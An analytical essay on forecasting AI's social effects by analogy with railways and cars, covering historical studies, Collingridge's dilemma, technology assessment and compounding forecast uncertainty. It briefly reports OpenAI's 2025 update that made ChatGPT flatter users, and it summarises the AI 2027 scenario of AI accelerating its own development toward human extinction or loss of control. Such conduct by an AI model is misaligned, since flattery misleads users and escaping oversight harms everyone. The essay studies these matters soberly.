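AI has not been in wide use long enough to show its larger social effects, so forecasters have to rely on evidence from older technologies. The value of that evidence depends on how similar the technologies are. NASA funded an early test of this approach in 1962, when it gave the American Academy of Arts and Sciences $181,000 to study how the space programme might affect society. The academy's committee chose the railway as its main comparison.

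### What railways could teach about rockets

Bruce Mazlish, a historian at MIT, edited the resulting book, *The Railroad and the Space Program* (1965). Most of its contributors wrote about railways and added a few paragraphs on space at the end. In a review, the economist Kenneth Boulding compared these paragraphs to the tributes to Marxism-Leninism in otherwise sensible Russian works.

Mazlish was more careful in his own essay. He thought an analogy was worth making only if it compared whole systems and allowed for how the world had changed in between. He drew five general rules from the railway, and the history of the car supports at least three of them. An invention helps some places and blights others, as families in the path of urban expressways found. Its effects also differ from stage to stage. By 1970, the interstates had drawn only about half as many people out of the central cities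 as they eventually would. National habits shape the outcome too, as when British planning law kept houses off much of the land around London. The other two rules were that an invention has many results, which researchers should study together, and that another technology could usually achieve the same economic goal. All five are good advice about what to look for, but none is enough to predict what a particular invention will do.

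The economic historian Robert Fogel got further by asking how the space programme differed from the railways. Americans could have moved much of their freight by water or wagon, so he thought railways had mainly made existing activities cheaper. Only rockets could reach space, so he expected the programme's most important results to be knowledge that nobody could get any other way. That forecast looks good for planetary science, but satellites for weather, television and navigation have probably changed daily life more than any discovery about Mars.

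In 1987 Anthony Pascal argued that new communications technology was removing the advantage of being close together, so cities would continue to dissolve (Pitkin, *A Historical Perspective of Technology and Planning*, 2001). Wells had reasoned in much the same way about fast transport in 1901. But early evidence from the planning historian Peter Hall, cited by Pitkin, showed cities keeping their advantages as places to work and do business. Pascal's argument was too simple because cheaper communication removed only one of the reasons for living in a city.

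Raymond Bauer, a social psychologist at Harvard Business School, was the driving force behind the academy's project. He concluded from the railway book that historians had still not fully worked out how railways affected society, even after a century of writing about it. His *Second-Order Consequences* (1969), written with Richard Rosenbloom and Laure Sharp, used analogies to suggest where effects might appear. Bauer wanted to detect those effects with social indicators, meaning regular statistics on matters such as health, schooling and crime. He accepted that any one set of indicators could suit at most a few of its possible uses.

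The Finnish political scientist Ilkka Heiskanen, in his review *Kirjallisuuden tarkastelua*, wrote that a year earlier he would probably have praised the book for studying technological change while it was still happening, but that he had become more critical after watching politicians dismiss warnings about pollution. He found the book's results scattered and doubted that comparing one technology with another amounted to a theory, or even a model. He complained that the book traced how knowledge spread from the space programme to other fields but didn't ask who gained or lost power as a result. He suspected that NASA's funding was part of the reason, and joked that the researchers could rock the boat as long as they left the boatyard alone. Much of the data on how people use AI belongs to the companies that sell it, so readers will have the same suspicion about many studies of its effects.

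### Five differences between cars and AI

| | Cars | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of adoption | From 5 to 190 per 1,000 Americans in 20 years (1910–1930) | ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users within three years of its release |
| Fixed infrastructure | Roads and suburbs last for generations | Chips last a few years, power plants and data-centre buildings for decades |
| Change while spreading | Faster, safer and more comfortable, but used for much the same trips | Best score on the FrontierMath test rose from 41 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent by September 2026 |
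| Who can reverse a choice | Governments, slowly and at great cost | The company that runs a model, within days; nobody, once the public has downloaded it |
| Ability to act or forecast | None without a driver | Carries out tasks and makes forecasts |

ChatGPT spread quickly because the basic version was free and ran on phones and computers that people already owned, whereas a family buying a car in 1925 might have to commit a fifth of its income. Anyone judging by the number of users would therefore overestimate how far people have reorganized their lives around AI. At the end of 2025, people did only 5.7 percent of work tasks with its help, although the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion by July 2026. Second-order effects also depend on how fast employers, schools and courts adapt, and faster software doesn't by itself make them adapt faster. Adoption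 has also been slow where AI has to move through the physical world, as in Waymo's taxis.

The car's effects were hard to undo largely because they were built into roads and buildings. AI needs less construction where people use it, so a bad decision may be easier to correct. But people and institutions can lose the ability to return to how they worked before. If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, for example, they could not have made up the shortage quickly.

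A sociologist writing about the car in 1925 knew what a car could do and could expect the car of 1940 to do roughly the same. Forecasters of AI's effects also have to predict how the technology itself will change. This suggests that, if anything, they will be right less often than forecasters of the car were. Because AI keeps changing, evidence about it also goes out of date quickly. A careful study of how programmers worked with the models of 2024 may be a poor guide to how they work now.

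Companies can withdraw an AI model much faster than a state can move a road. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and began to remove it three days later. That August the company replaced an older model that many users had grown attached to, then restored it for paying customers within days because users complained. The company made the decision each time, and users could only protest. A company can't withdraw a model whose files anyone can download, because copies remain on other people's computers.

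The last difference is that traffic forecasters had to predict only what people would do, while forecasters of AI's effects also have to predict what AI systems will do with the tasks people give them, including the task of helping to design their successors. AI systems can also make forecasts themselves, which could improve on the human record. But British car forecasters shared a mistake for a long time even without AI, and if banks, ministries and employers all consult the same few models, they may all make the same mistake at once.

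### Three views of AI's future

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's economic and social effects will take decades to unfold. They treat inventing a method, building useful products, and changing how people and organizations work as separate steps, the last being the slowest. Factories, for example, needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. They also expect safety rules to slow AI wherever mistakes are dangerous. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean that AI's effects will be small.

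The history of the car mostly fits this view. Cars were common in the United States by 1930, but the interstates and the enclosed shopping mall arrived only in the 1950s. The news from 2026 partly fits it. Models improved at mathematics far faster than most people had predicted, yet in October Todd still reported no large effect on national income or employment. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, but we would also see it shortly before a rapid change. AI revenue has grown faster than even enthusiasts forecast, which is harder to reconcile with slow adoption.

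*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a much faster course, in which a fictional company uses AI to speed up its own AI research. By March 2027 its systems outperform the best human programmers, and by the end of that year they far exceed people at almost everything. One of the scenario's two endings leads to human extinction, and in the other a small group of people keeps control. In 2026 the team estimated that events had moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. If that pace held, the milestones set for the end of 2027 would fall between spring 2028 and early 2029.

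The history of cars cannot test the central claim of *AI 2027*, that AI will speed up the development of better AI, because cars never designed better cars. Supporters of the claim could still point out that industry sometimes changes very quickly, as when American factories stopped making civilian cars in February 1942 and switched to tanks and aircraft within months. They could also note that British forecasters underestimated the number of cars for thirty years. A sceptic could reply that the next generation, having learned from those mistakes, assumed that a boom would continue and predicted far too many.

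Oxenfeldt (1973), in *Futurism*, a review of forecasting methods for the US Navy, thought that forecasts of a single measurable quantity might come fairly close, but that precise forecasts of society as a whole were almost unthinkable. He wrote that even when futurists described many possible futures, the real one would probably be missing. The details of *AI 2027* could therefore be wrong even if its warning about speed is right.

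The two teams disagree less than their titles suggest. In a joint article of November 2025, they agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until systems could do almost everything people can, and would stop being one if such systems arrived and came into use soon. They disagree mainly about whether and when that will happen, and the history of the car cannot settle that question.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a danger that people could eventually lose influence for good, even without a sudden leap in AI's ability or an AI that seeks power. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of these roles, governments and companies will have less reason to respond to what people want. Each replacement might look sensible, and anyone who held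 back would fall behind competitors. Companies could then use their profits to influence laws, which could speed up further replacement.

Of the three arguments, this one draws the most support from the history of the car. American fuel taxes paid for roads, and the roads encouraged more driving, which brought in more fuel tax. Village shops closed after enough customers had bought cars, which left people without cars worse off, although nobody had decided to harm them. Customs also changed, as pedestrians came to accept that streets belonged to traffic.

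The history of cars supports the claim that small, reasonable choices can add up to something few people wanted, but it gives no example of the new part of the argument, that a whole population could lose the power to object. Residents eventually stopped some freeways because politicians still needed their votes, and the car never made workers or taxpayers unnecessary.

### How uncertainty compounds

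All three views depend on a chain of events, and a forecast of a specific social effect can fail at any link. If P stands for probability, then

P(effect) = P(capability) × P(adoption given capability) × P(response given adoption) × P(predicted direction given response)

Suppose someone predicts that AI tutors will reduce private-school enrolment by 2035. The forecaster thinks there is an 80 percent chance that AI will be able to tutor as well as a good teacher. If it can, there is a 70 percent chance that most families will use it. If they do, there is a 50 percent chance that the number of children in private schools will change noticeably as a result, and if it changes, a 60 percent chance that it will fall rather than rise. The probability of the whole forecast is

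0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.168

or about 17 percent, although no single step looked unlikely. As in Ogburn's chain from cars to births, errors in the steps multiply. If each probability were 0.1 higher, the result would be 30 percent, and if each were 0.1 lower, it would be 8 percent.

A broad category of effect can still be likely, because it can come true in many ways. Suppose AI tutoring could change education in ten specific ways, each with the same probabilities. All ten need the technology to work and families to use it, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. Given that, each effect has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. If the ten are otherwise independent, the chance of at least one is

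0.56 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰) = 0.54

Once the technology works and most families use it, the first factor becomes 1 and the chance of at least one effect rises to 97 percent, while each specific effect still has only a 30 percent chance. Real effects are seldom independent, so the true chance of at least one would be below 97 percent. Someone in 1925 who could see that the car would change shopping, but not how, was in roughly this position. A school board can do little with a forecast that education will change somehow, except leave room for change in its plans.

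The formula also assumes that the forecast itself changes nothing. The encyclopedia article *Social Forecasting* gives the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because a prediction of its failure leads customers to withdraw their money. Forecasts can also prevent what they predict, and scoring them only by accuracy would count a successful warning as a miss. Oxenfeldt thought that much of the purpose of futurism was to make sure that some of the predicted events never happened.

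### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become so much a part of the economy and daily life that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

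The second half of the dilemma fits the car well. *Public attitudes toward present and future technologies* (La Porte and Metlay, 1974) reports surveys of Californians in 1972 and 1974, after three decades of smog and protests against freeways. Both times, more than 70 percent said that cars had made life better, and about 16 percent said that cars had made it worse. A government that wanted to restrict cars would have faced a public that depended on them and mostly liked them.

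The first half is less convincing, because people foresaw some of the harm early. A chemist warned about leaded petrol before it went on sale, and officials had a good estimate of how many people urban highways would displace. The public could foresee harm too. In 1974, La Porte and Metlay asked people whether more technology would help with each of ten problems. The privacy of personal records was the only one that more people expected technology to make worse (42 percent) than better (32 percent). In such cases, early knowledge did not lead to early control because the people who would benefit from going ahead had more power than those who would be harmed.

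### Technology assessment

Technology assessment is an attempt to solve the first half of the dilemma by studying likely effects before governments commit themselves. Emilio Daddario, a congressman from Connecticut, promoted the idea and wrote the foreword to Bauer's 1969 book. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, and Daddario became its first director.

In February 1979 the office published *Changes in the Future Use and Characteristics of the Automobile Transportation System*, a forecast to 2000. The office expected Americans to keep relying on the car and to drive more, and congestion to get worse. Both forecasts were right. Total driving rose by about 80 percent between 1979 and 2000, and the time the average big-city commuter lost to congestion roughly doubled between 1982 and 2000. But these were fairly safe predictions, since they extended obvious trends.

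The study also warned that petroleum could become scarce and much more expensive. The warning seemed right within months, when the Iranian revolution set off an oil crisis, but by 1998 oil was cheaper, after inflation, than at any time since the early 1970s. The study was about cars, but by 2000 nearly half of the new vehicles that American households bought were vans, pickups and sport utility vehicles, which official statistics counted as light trucks.

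A good assessment doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. Congress closed the office in 1995, and a few weeks later it barred the Transportation Department from spending money on stricter fuel-economy standards, a ban it renewed for several years. No one has compared similar decisions made with and without the office's advice, so its influence is hard to measure. Its reports typically took a year or two. In November 2024, the best AI models solved less than 2 percent of FrontierMath's problems. They passed 90 percent before a two-year study begun that month would have appeared.

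### Early indicators and reversible decisions

Bauer's alternative was to watch for effects as they appear. This has worked when people knew what to measure and somebody had the authority to respond. The national survey of 1976–80 showed blood lead falling as sales of leaded petrol fell, which helped federal regulators justify cutting the lead in petrol by about 90 percent in the mid-1980s. But the survey came half a century after the first warning about leaded petrol. Within three years of ChatGPT's release, payroll records showed a relative fall in young workers' employment in jobs exposed to AI. That is fast by historical standards, though economists still disagree about the cause.

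Collingridge put less faith in prediction. He advised governments to choose technologies and policies whose mistakes they could detect quickly and correct easily, even if another choice looked slightly better. Stockholm tried something close to this in 2006, when it ran a seven-month trial of charging drivers to enter or leave the city centre. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth and rose again when the trial ended. Many residents had opposed the charge before the trial, but a majority of the city's voters supported it in a referendum afterwards, and it became permanent in 2007. The trial settled a question that years of forecasts had not, but officials could switch the charge off, which made it much easier to test than an expressway.

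Some decisions about AI can work the same way. California could bar Waymo from freeways in November 2026 because the company needed the state's permission to operate there, and the state can restore it if the cars improve. A school district can try AI tutors in a few schools and compare them with the others. Such trials are less informative about effects that appear only when nearly everyone has adopted a technology, such as the closing of the village shop. They also protect people only while the old arrangement still exists. If the district lets its teachers go during the trial and then cancels the software, it will have to find new teachers.
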